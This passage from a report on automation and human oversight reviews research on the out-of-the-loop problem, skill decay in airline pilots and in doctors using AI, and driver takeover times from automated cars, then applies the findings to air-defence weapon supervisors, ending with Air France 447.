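- **There were few crews.** With eight, the experiment could have missed a real difference in how well they handled the fault.
- **Nobody measured routine performance.** Without it, the experiment could not show whether gains in normal operation came with losses after a failure.

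Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and the debate continued in commentaries published in 2024. Some of the five objections remain more convincing than others.

The objection that there were too few crews is now much weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and still found none on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Endsley repeated the objection in 2024 without addressing this reanalysis.

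The operators' ratings are also inconclusive. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that crews might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, and self-ratings of awareness are unreliable. The crews' unease is therefore only weak evidence that they had lost track of the plant, though it is a reason to investigate further.

The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. Endsley added that asking questions at the end of the scenario lets operators answer with hindsight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve had troubled the crews throughout, so they did not have to recall an isolated event. They also said the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking method whose scores had correlated with those of a freeze-style test in two studies. That correlation supports the eye-tracking method, but the questionnaire replaced eye tracking with ratings of importance. The claim that automation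 raised awareness therefore remains doubtful. Jamieson and Skraaning also complained, fairly, that the meta-analysis had accepted very indirect measures of awareness.

The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. It could still test whether people handle failures worse with more automation, which is the part that matters most to a supervisor.

### What counts as a failure

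The disagreement over the valve grew into a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that both very narrow and very broad definitions limit what a model of human performance can explain. They used three aviation events to challenge narrow definitions and proposed their own classification, which includes cases where a faulty sensor gives wrong data to software that is otherwise working as designed.

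Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, agreed with them that the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. The same distinction applies to weapons, where a console can misidentify an airliner because its classification software is faulty or because sound software has received a wrong altitude. Either way, the operator sees the same wrong symbol. A useful experiment would include both kinds of fault, but researchers have mostly simulated a narrow range. Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures from studies of driving automation and found only two studies with a systemic fault of the bad-sensor kind.

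The way experiments schedule failures also limits what a weapons designer can learn from them, and it can bias the results in either direction. Researchers usually make failures random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them. Professionals often know the conditions in which their equipment performs badly and may watch it more closely then, which would make the laboratory results too pessimistic. Most experiments also include several failures in one session, and people who miss the first tend to do better on later ones. An operator whose system has worked for months gets no such practice, so the results could also be too optimistic.

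Endsley also argued more broadly that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that do not find it do not refute it. Some of the studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cited in support were also very small. One had only three participants in each condition. Another tested 20 professional air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked and tended to do better without it when it was unreliable, though the latter difference was not significant (p = .14). Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model predicts a general effect of automation, so its supporters should either demonstrate that effect in realistic settings or revise the model to specify when it applies.

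### The accident record

Endsley also pointed to real accidents involving experienced crews. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in which automation played a part. Endsley sorted them and found out-of-the-loop or awareness problems in 58%, confusion about what the automation was doing in 27%, and difficulty directing it in 36%. Some cases involved more than one of these problems.

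One of the clearest cases is the 1995 crash of a Tarom Airbus A310 after take-off from Bucharest in heavy snow. The right engine's throttle jammed at take-off thrust while the automatic throttle system slowly reduced the left engine to idle. The uneven thrust rolled the aircraft left until it was almost upside down. The crew made only small corrections with the rudder and elevator, and reduced the right engine's excess thrust too late, if at all. The recorded action, seconds before impact, was to bring back the left throttle. As with the valve in the nuclear experiment, the fault began in a component, and the automation kept operating despite it.

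The list cannot show how often such failures happen, because Gawron selected cases that involved automation and the list has no count of the flights on which automation prevented an accident or a crew took over successfully. It also doesn't compare aircraft with more and less automation, so it cannot test the lumberjack effect. All but two of the cases date from 1972 to 1996, and most come from a single FAA report. They range from fatal crashes to a wrong descent setting over San Diego that the crew caught. The list does establish that professional crews in real operations, and not only students in laboratories, can lose track of automation.

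The case for the lumberjack effect in weapons rests on a moderately consistent laboratory trend, with no reliable estimate of its size. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a designer cannot use it to predict how much worse a trained air-defence crew would do with a more automated console when the automation fails. But their own experiment offers little reassurance about such a crew, because the nuclear operators had an aid that did not mislead them and half an hour to discover the stuck valve before it mattered. When a console wrongly labels an airliner hostile, the aid itself misleads the operator, who may have only seconds to discover the error.

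## How unused skills fade

An operator who spots a wrong label in time still has to do the machine's job, perhaps for the first time in months. Bainbridge expected the skill to have decayed by then but had no figures on how quickly. Researchers have since tested for this decay in airline pilots and, more recently, in doctors who work with AI.

### What can fade

Hand control is the trained use of eyes and hands, such as holding an aircraft on its approach path or keeping a cursor on a moving track. Procedures are fixed sequences of steps, such as those for switching a console from automatic to manual operation. Operators need judgement when no procedure fits, for example when two sensors give different heights for the same aircraft.

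These abilities fade over months, however alert the operator is, and take practice to restore. Situation awareness, by contrast, can be lost within one watch, and a careful look at the display or a briefing from a colleague may restore it in minutes. A rested, fully briefed operator who has just come on shift may know exactly what is in the air and still be poor at classifying a track by hand. Another who classified tracks by hand yesterday can lose awareness by daydreaming for ten minutes.

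When an operator takes over, lost awareness and faded skill make each other worse. An operator who has lost awareness of the situation must rebuild it, which takes skills such as knowing which display to check first, which reading to doubt and what a normal approach looks like. If those skills have faded, rebuilding takes longer while the aircraft keep moving. An operator with only one of these problems can still rely on the remaining skill or awareness, but a long-serving supervisor of reliable automation may have both. This is an inference, since none of the studies below varied awareness and skill separately.

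### What airline pilots kept and lost

Hand control seems to last better than the thinking that goes with it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Hand control held up well if the pilots had learned it thoroughly, but their recall of procedures, sense of where the aircraft was and ability to recognise abnormal situations had all deteriorated.

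Casner and colleagues studied whether automation causes skills to fade even in pilots who keep flying. They had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, spend about five hours in a simulator. A copilot working with the researchers carried out orders but gave no advice. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) switched off.

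The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Flying an arrival with both aids off, they strayed from the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions, from the assigned speed on 7 and from the assigned altitude on 5. With the autopilot flying, there were 0 course deviations, 4 speed deviations and 1 altitude deviation. The differences were not statistically significant, but with a sample of 16, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Speed control was weaker in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when pilots flying by hand missed 14 of 64 speed assignments.

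The researchers then took away the computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
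| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a navigation error. The results for the first two tasks suggest that the pilots still knew how to work the equipment. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were in the flight. Four of them read a new altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Pilots can evidently remember the steps of a procedure even when their habit of asking "where am I, and what comes next?" has weakened.

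The pilots were also poor at diagnosing instrument faults. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of them and then introduced three. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not investigate. When a pilot's own altimeter lagged, all 16 commented on it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

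When every airspeed reading failed, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

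An experimenter also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the route computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), but their hand flying was no less accurate. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation and diagnostic skills if they mentally follow the flight while the automation flies, and lose them if they "set it and forget it".

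That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The researchers measured mind wandering and errors in the same session, so the pilots who did badly may have been inattentive that day without having lost more skill than the others. With 16 people, a correlation of 0.56 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. And nobody knew how well these pilots had navigated years earlier. The 1971 experiment did include a before-and-after comparison, and its similar pattern is the best reason to think that the 747 pilots had lost some skill.

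### Recent practice matters more than experience

Whether hand control is "mostly intact" depends on how strictly researchers judge it. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Finer measurements suggest that hand control declines without recent practice.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator. They flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak, although none had failed the licence check they had just taken.

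The number of approaches the pilots had flown by hand in the past month, which ranged from none to ten, predicted how well they flew, but their total flying hours did not. Pilots with more of these approaches held a steadier airspeed (r = −0.44 after allowing for total hours), and recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Years spent in less automated aircraft had no detectable effect on how closely pilots held their path or speed. Ebbatson examined some 70 measures of performance and found that twelve were linked to recent practice, all in the same direction. Three or four such links would be expected by chance.

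The cause could also run the other way, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22" because they might stray outside the permitted limits if they switched the automation off, but their skills would decay if they left it on. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots still avoid hand-flying because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. If the least confident pilots practise least, any loss of skill will lead them to practise even less, and their skills will decay further.

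In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. Those on short-haul routes made 16 or 17 landings a month, and those on long-haul routes made two or three. Each pilot flew an approach without the autopilot or flight director. Route type predicted accuracy better than any other factor measured, including total flying hours and time since flight school.

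The published abstract gives no effect sizes, but two related papers show how large the gap was. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) analysed the same 126 pilots and found that long-haul pilots strayed roughly twice as far from the ideal path in the most demanding part of the approach. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within for their licence. The effect sizes for average deviation were very large (r = 0.73 to 0.79).

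The captains in the smaller study had over four times as many flying hours as the first officers. Long-haul pilots spend most of their flying hours monitoring the autopilot during cruise, which gives them almost no practice at landing. An air-defence operator can likewise spend thousands of hours on watch without ever classifying a track by hand.

The groups differed in more than practice. The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the short-haul A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the aircraft from that of practice. In the 57-pilot study, the captains were also some 20 years older on average. Comparing such extreme groups makes any effect look larger than it would among typical pilots.

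### How fast skills fade

Earlier reviews, including a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it. Most of the studies they covered looked only at short periods without practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis, drew on 457 reports about skills that involve some physical movement.

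The research found that accuracy fades faster than speed. After people stopped practising, they lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training in about 6.5 months, and half of the speed in about 13 months. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about one standard deviation in a year, which is a large effect. An operator who is out of practice might therefore respond almost as fast as before but make more mistakes.

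These figures are averages over very different tasks, and the meta-analysis found that the rate may depend on the type and complexity of the task and on occasional chances to practise. A smaller meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found moderate to large losses after more than a day without use but no clear linear relationship with time. Neither establishes how long people in a particular job can safely go between practice sessions. The 2025 figures also provide little information about judgement, which Casner's pilots seemed to find harder to keep than manual control.

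### Doctors who work with AI

Studies of colonoscopy have tested whether using an AI system for a few months can affect experts' work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on.

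The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

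The study was observational, and several things other than lost skill could explain the drop.

- **Different patients.** Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.
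- **Regression to the mean.** The centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell the most. Some of them may have had an unusually good three months before the AI arrived.
- **Less effort without the AI.** Doctors knew when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that reliance on it made them less motivated and less focused when they worked alone.

Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is below their unaided rate before it arrived. Trials elsewhere have found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, which makes it more plausible that the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that if AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare aided with unaided examinations will exaggerate its benefit.

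The doctors' skill also seems to have dropped too much in three months for ordinary forgetting to be the cause. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average and still did almost half of their examinations unaided. If the AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely to have changed their attention or search habits. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. A change of this kind would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and it might reverse more quickly.

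In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less because they focus on other parts of the job. They considered this harmless only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. In reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

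A longer study, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), found no decline in unaided detection after the AI was introduced. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed over 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. Some of the researchers had developed the software, and one centre may not be typical. Even so, the result shows that working with AI need not weaken a skill, at least while people continue to use the skill without AI. The Polish result is too uncertain to establish that working with AI weakens skills.

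### What a weapons supervisor never practises

Pilots retain hand control better than the other abilities they rely on, and the pilot studies suggest that judgement is much easier to lose. Weapons supervisors need hand control least, since they can stop a launch by pressing a button, but they need judgement to decide whether to press it.

On routine watches, the supervisor gets plenty of practice at acknowledging alerts, working through menus and reporting to a commander. When the system runs automatically, the supervisor gets almost no practice at classifying a track from its raw radar returns, ranking several threats or choosing when to launch. Bainbridge pointed out that reliable automation also gives the supervisor little practice at taking over. Exercises can supply some of this practice, but crews that always rehearse the same few faults may do no better with an unfamiliar one, as happened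 with the pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments.

An airline pilot can practise by turning off the autopilot on a clear day and landing by hand. An air-defence crew could similarly practise by classifying ordinary air traffic without the software's labels. But it cannot safely do this during a missile attack, when the skill matters most, and many operators may never see a real engagement.

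None of these studies tested weapon crews. The closest evidence is a remark by Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) that procedural skills can decay noticeably within weeks in groups as different as astronauts, chemical operators and Army riflemen. Firing a rifle depends heavily on hand control and drill, so the rate at which riflemen lose skill is a poor guide to how quickly operators lose the ability to judge whether a track is an airliner. The studies give no figure for how long an air-defence operator can go without classifying tracks by hand before making more mistakes, or for how much regular simulator sessions slow the decline. Crews could be better prepared than the pilot studies imply if they exercise often, or less prepared if they lack real engagements.

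Future crews may also have weaker manual skills than the pilot studies suggest, because those studies mostly tested people who had once been good at the manual task. All 16 of Casner's pilots had trained extensively in hand-flying before they came to rely on automation, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold if airlines cut back that training. Friedrich (2021) repeats Veillette's 1995 concern that pilots who start out on a highly automated flight deck may never develop much manual skill.

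An air defence operator who spent years identifying tracks on an older console could restore that skill with refresher training if it faded. A recruit whose console has always labelled the tracks may never have learned the skill, and would need to learn the job from the beginning. Annual tests of that recruit would show no decline, and a commander could easily mistake the steady score for a retained skill.

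## What happens when a person takes over: evidence from driving and flying

An operator with a poor picture of the situation and faded skills may still have to take control within seconds. Researchers have timed such takeovers most often in driving simulators, using cars that drive themselves until they meet something they cannot handle and then alert the driver. There are fewer measurements from flying, but the flight recorders of Air France 447 recorded four minutes in which a crew took over from automation and never worked out what was happening.

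### From the alert to steady control

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway. An alarm sounds because a vehicle has broken down ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up, put down the phone, take the wheel, work out where the other cars are, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. The driver then has to bring the car back under steady control.

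The steps a driver goes through when taking over from automation overlap. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, describe physical, visual and mental preparations that all begin at the alert, and any of the three can take the longest. For example, a driver who is eating may decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food. After the first action, the driver watches its effect and makes corrections.

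Researchers have timed parts of this sequence. Gold and colleagues measured the early steps in a simulator in 2013. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) averaged the time to the first control action across 129 studies. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested how long people need to build a picture of the traffic. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) recorded how long steering takes to settle.

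| Step | Typical time from the start | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 seconds | Gold and colleagues |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 seconds | Gold and colleagues |
| First steering or braking action | 2.7 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Eyes check the mirrors | About 3 seconds | Gold and colleagues |
| Driver knows how many cars there are and where | 7 to 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
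| Driver knows which cars are faster or slower | 20 seconds or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Steering settles | 35 to 40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |

The figures come from different people in different situations, so they show the order of the steps better than the exact gaps between them. Still, the first action clearly tends to come before the driver understands the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, reports that when Gold's drivers had five seconds before a collision, they first steered or braked after 2.1 seconds on average. That is sooner than drivers in the experiment typically checked their mirrors, so a driver who swerves at that point may not know whether the next lane is empty.

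Takeover time, the usual measure in this research, runs from the alert, or from the failure or hazard if there is no alert, until the driver first uses the controls. Researchers commonly define that first action as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A short takeover time therefore shows that the driver reacted quickly, but not that the reaction was right.

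### What speeds up or slows the first action

The 129 studies gave 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues looked at experiments that compared two conditions.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| A long time budget | A short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
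| Holding a device | Not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | No other task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| An alert | No alert | 0.58 seconds faster |
| An alert by sound or vibration | A visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover | First takeover | 1.00 second faster |

The result for sound and vibration comes from five or fewer studies, but it makes sense, because a driver looking at a phone can miss a light on the dashboard. Once the alert included sound or vibration, its exact design mattered little. Alerts that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers react faster on average, although they might still have helped drivers choose a better response.

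Holding something delays takeovers so much partly because moving an arm back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, likewise found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands delayed takeovers more than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind. A weapons supervisor already seated at the console would avoid some of this delay, unless they were holding a telephone or typing a report.

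Drivers who had to keep watching the road also took over faster than those allowed to look away. Zhang and colleagues estimated average takeover times of about 1.6 and 2.2 seconds for the two groups, using a statistical model that held other conditions constant. The drivers who had to watch the road are more like a weapons supervisor, whose job is to watch.

As in the experiments on automation failures, repeated practice probably makes the overall average too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a participant's first. Drivers also responded about half a second sooner when they could anticipate a takeover, for example from the traffic or the weather.

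### Slow responses and the average

An average takeover time can look safe even when some drivers would crash. If nine out of ten drivers take over in two seconds and the tenth takes nine seconds, their average is 2.7 seconds, almost the same as the average across the 129 studies. If the car gives seven seconds' warning, the tenth driver hits the obstacle, even though the average is more than four seconds shorter than the warning.

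Real takeover times have this lopsided shape because they can't fall below zero, but a driver who is confused, asleep or putting away a laptop can take very long to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had much more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). Anything that delays the typical driver by a second may therefore delay the slowest driver by several seconds.

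The published averages also leave out some of the worst cases, because a driver who never responded had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extremely rare delays and that their analysis cannot establish how much warning is safe.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that takeover times vary widely when drivers are not rushed. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over during ordinary motorway driving at 70 miles per hour. The drivers monitored the automation in one drive and read a newspaper in another. Takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and drivers were slower and varied more when they had been reading.

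Long passive monitoring cannot explain the slowest of these responses, because requests arrived at random intervals of only 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers may have seen no reason to rush. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' concern that designers would base warning times for routine takeovers on emergency experiments. A driver given only seven seconds to resume control when leaving a motorway may swerve or brake hard, which can endanger other people even if the road had no hazard before.

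### Why drivers with more time take longer

The time budget is how long a person has to act before it is too late to change the outcome, such as the seconds left before a collision. Across the 129 studies, people took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations, 3.03 in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 in those with little urgency. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown waited almost 20 seconds on average before taking over.

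Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. With time to spare, a driver can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. People's reactions slow with age, but age had no consistent effect on takeover time, which also suggests that takeover time reflects choice as well as physical limits. Soares, Lobo and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021) and also found that drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, because they were under less pressure to act.

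Part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure it. A driver who needs six seconds to take over can do so if the time budget is ten seconds, but will crash first if it is four. Short budgets therefore remove slow responses from the data and lower the average takeover time, even if every driver tries equally hard.

Drivers with a longer time budget do not always take over more slowly. In the figures Liang and colleagues compiled, Wu and colleagues' drivers averaged 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, but 3.08 seconds with 15 seconds. Huang and Pitts found almost no difference between budgets of four and seven seconds. Clark and Feng's drivers were slightly faster with the longer of two budgets. Extra time seems to slow people down only when they have a use for it and know, or can see, that they have it.

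Drivers who get less warning before a takeover respond faster, but often worse. In Gold's study, drivers braked and steered more abruptly with five seconds' warning than with seven. In an experiment by Mok and colleagues, few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, and drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Minimising takeover time could therefore make takeovers more dangerous.

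Liang and colleagues propose treating the time budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to choose and complete a manoeuvre after the driver's first input. In ten experiments that reported the necessary figures, average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the time budgets the researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Most of the recommended time therefore came after the first input. These figures are rough because the experiments used different speeds, hazards and standards of success, and the researchers could recommend only budgets close to those they had tested.

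Recommended time budgets in the review range from five to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed figure suits every driver and situation, and suggest that cars should predict how long the driver will need and set the warning accordingly. They hypothesize that takeovers improve as the budget grows and then slowly worsen, because drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. The review calls for experiments to test this. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure a good takeover. Hard braking, for example, can leave a wide gap to the obstacle, which rates well for distance but poorly for comfort.

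A system can adapt its warning only if it can detect its limits well in advance. A car can do that as it approaches the end of a mapped motorway, but in an air-defence engagement the attacker determines how much time is available.

### Rebuilding the picture

Lu and colleagues tested how quickly people can understand a scene by showing 34 participants animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four to six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

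People understood the basic layout first, and could tell which lane cars were in after about three seconds. Their count of the cars stopped improving significantly after seven seconds, and their estimates of distance after about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. Participants looked back and forth between the road and mirrors at first, then glanced at the mirrors less as time passed, which fits this order because a person has to find a car before watching how it moves.

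The delay in judging speed matters most for level 3 awareness, or projection. A driver who knows there is a car in the next lane, but not that it is catching up, may pull out in front of it. An air-defence operator also needs to know how a track is moving, although a console can make this easier by displaying its speed as a number.

Participants who felt they had enough time placed the cars no more accurately than those who felt rushed, so a supervisor's confidence is a weak guide to whether a takeover is safe.

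A real takeover probably requires more time than the experiment suggests. Participants were watching the screen from the start, had nothing else to do and did not have to choose an action. But they did have to remember every car, including some that a driver could safely ignore. Samuel and colleagues (2016) tested a task closer to driving in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*. Their participants took control four, six, eight or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard, while a comparison group drove by hand throughout. Lu and colleagues report that those who took over needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the comparison group.

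### Bringing the car back under control

Even a driver who has resumed steering may not steer well at first. Merat and colleagues tested this in a moving simulator that showed a motorway with gentle curves. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver drove by hand for a minute before the automation resumed.

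For about the first ten seconds after taking over, drivers made few steering corrections. Corrections then rose sharply, and the car's position in its lane varied more. Steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. It had looked steady at first only because the car was still roughly on course and the drivers had barely begun to control it.

Drivers did somewhat better when the automation switched off at regular intervals. They kept their eyes on the road more steadily and made more of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues attribute the difference largely to whether drivers expected the change. However, drivers in the second case were always distracted when they regained control, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of surprise and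 inattention.

These takeovers involved no immediate hazard, so participants had little reason to hurry, and the 40 seconds does not measure how long a driver needs to avoid a crash. The sample size is also uncertain. The paper reports results for 37 drivers, but 46 people completed the study and 12 had missing data, which leaves 34. The experiment does show that control can get worse well after a driver has taken the wheel. Bainbridge described the same risk in plant operators who overcorrect after taking over.

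The finding is more relevant to an operator who switches a console to manual during a raid, and then has to identify and prioritise tracks by hand, than to a weapons supervisor who vetoes a launch, because the supervisor has no steering to stabilise.

### Silent failures

In almost all of these experiments, the driver is told when to take over. In a silent failure, the automation stops working properly without an alert, and the person has to discover the problem. McDonald and colleagues give the example of a car that follows the lane markings wrongly but sounds no alert, because its limited sensors cannot detect the error.

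Soares and colleagues distinguish an automated driving system's known limits from its malfunctions. If the manual warns that the system does not work on city streets, an attentive driver can prepare to take over when leaving the motorway. A malfunction comes from something the designers did not foresee, so the driver has no list of signs to look for. Some malfunctions still trigger a warning, for example when a sensor breaks down completely. Malfunctions are hardest for a driver to catch when a brittle system, one that fails abruptly outside the conditions its designers planned for, appears to be working normally.

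In their review, McDonald and colleagues list silent failures, the time budget, repeated exposure to takeovers and handheld tasks among the main influences on takeover time. They also found that drivers taking over from automation respond much as they do in emergencies when driving manually, but later, which is consistent with the out-of-the-loop problem.

There is little evidence on how much harder silent failures are to handle. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times collected by Zhang and colleagues came from takeovers without an alert. Direct comparisons suggest that leaving out the alert slows takeovers by 0.58 seconds, but this figure probably understates the problem. Timing starts when a critical event begins, such as a car braking ahead, and a gradual fault may have no obvious starting point. The averages also exclude drivers who never noticed anything.

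Across all the studies, groups without an alert were a little faster than groups with one (2.40 seconds against 2.75), probably because researchers usually left out alerts when testing partial automation, where drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. Two years after the review, *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021) still described silent failures as a research gap and reported a simulator experiment to help fill it.

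A wrong identification on an air-defence console is a silent failure, meaning that nothing alerts the operator to the error. If the software labels an airliner hostile, it may well sound an alarm, but only about the supposed attacker. Takeover times from alerted drivers are therefore a best case for this kind of mistake, because they exclude the time an operator needs to suspect that the software is wrong.

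### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and soon afterward so did the automatic control of engine thrust. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

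When the automation handed over control, the aircraft was in level flight with two working engines. It was harder to fly than usual, but holding roughly the same nose angle and engine power would have kept it safe until the airspeed readings returned. The pilots could still see the nose angle and engine settings, but they had no reliable airspeed for a time, the same fault briefly lowered the displayed altitude by about 300 feet, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air.

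| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose, and the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft nears 38,000 feet, stalls and begins to fall |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain is back in the cockpit, and the continuous warning stops |
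| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

This was a fast takeover by the measure used in driving studies. The co-pilot had his hands on the controls almost at once, and his colleague noticed the missing airspeed within seconds, so the crew had some level 1 awareness, but they did not reach level 2. The pilot flying mostly kept pulling the nose up, and nobody in the cockpit clearly identified the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

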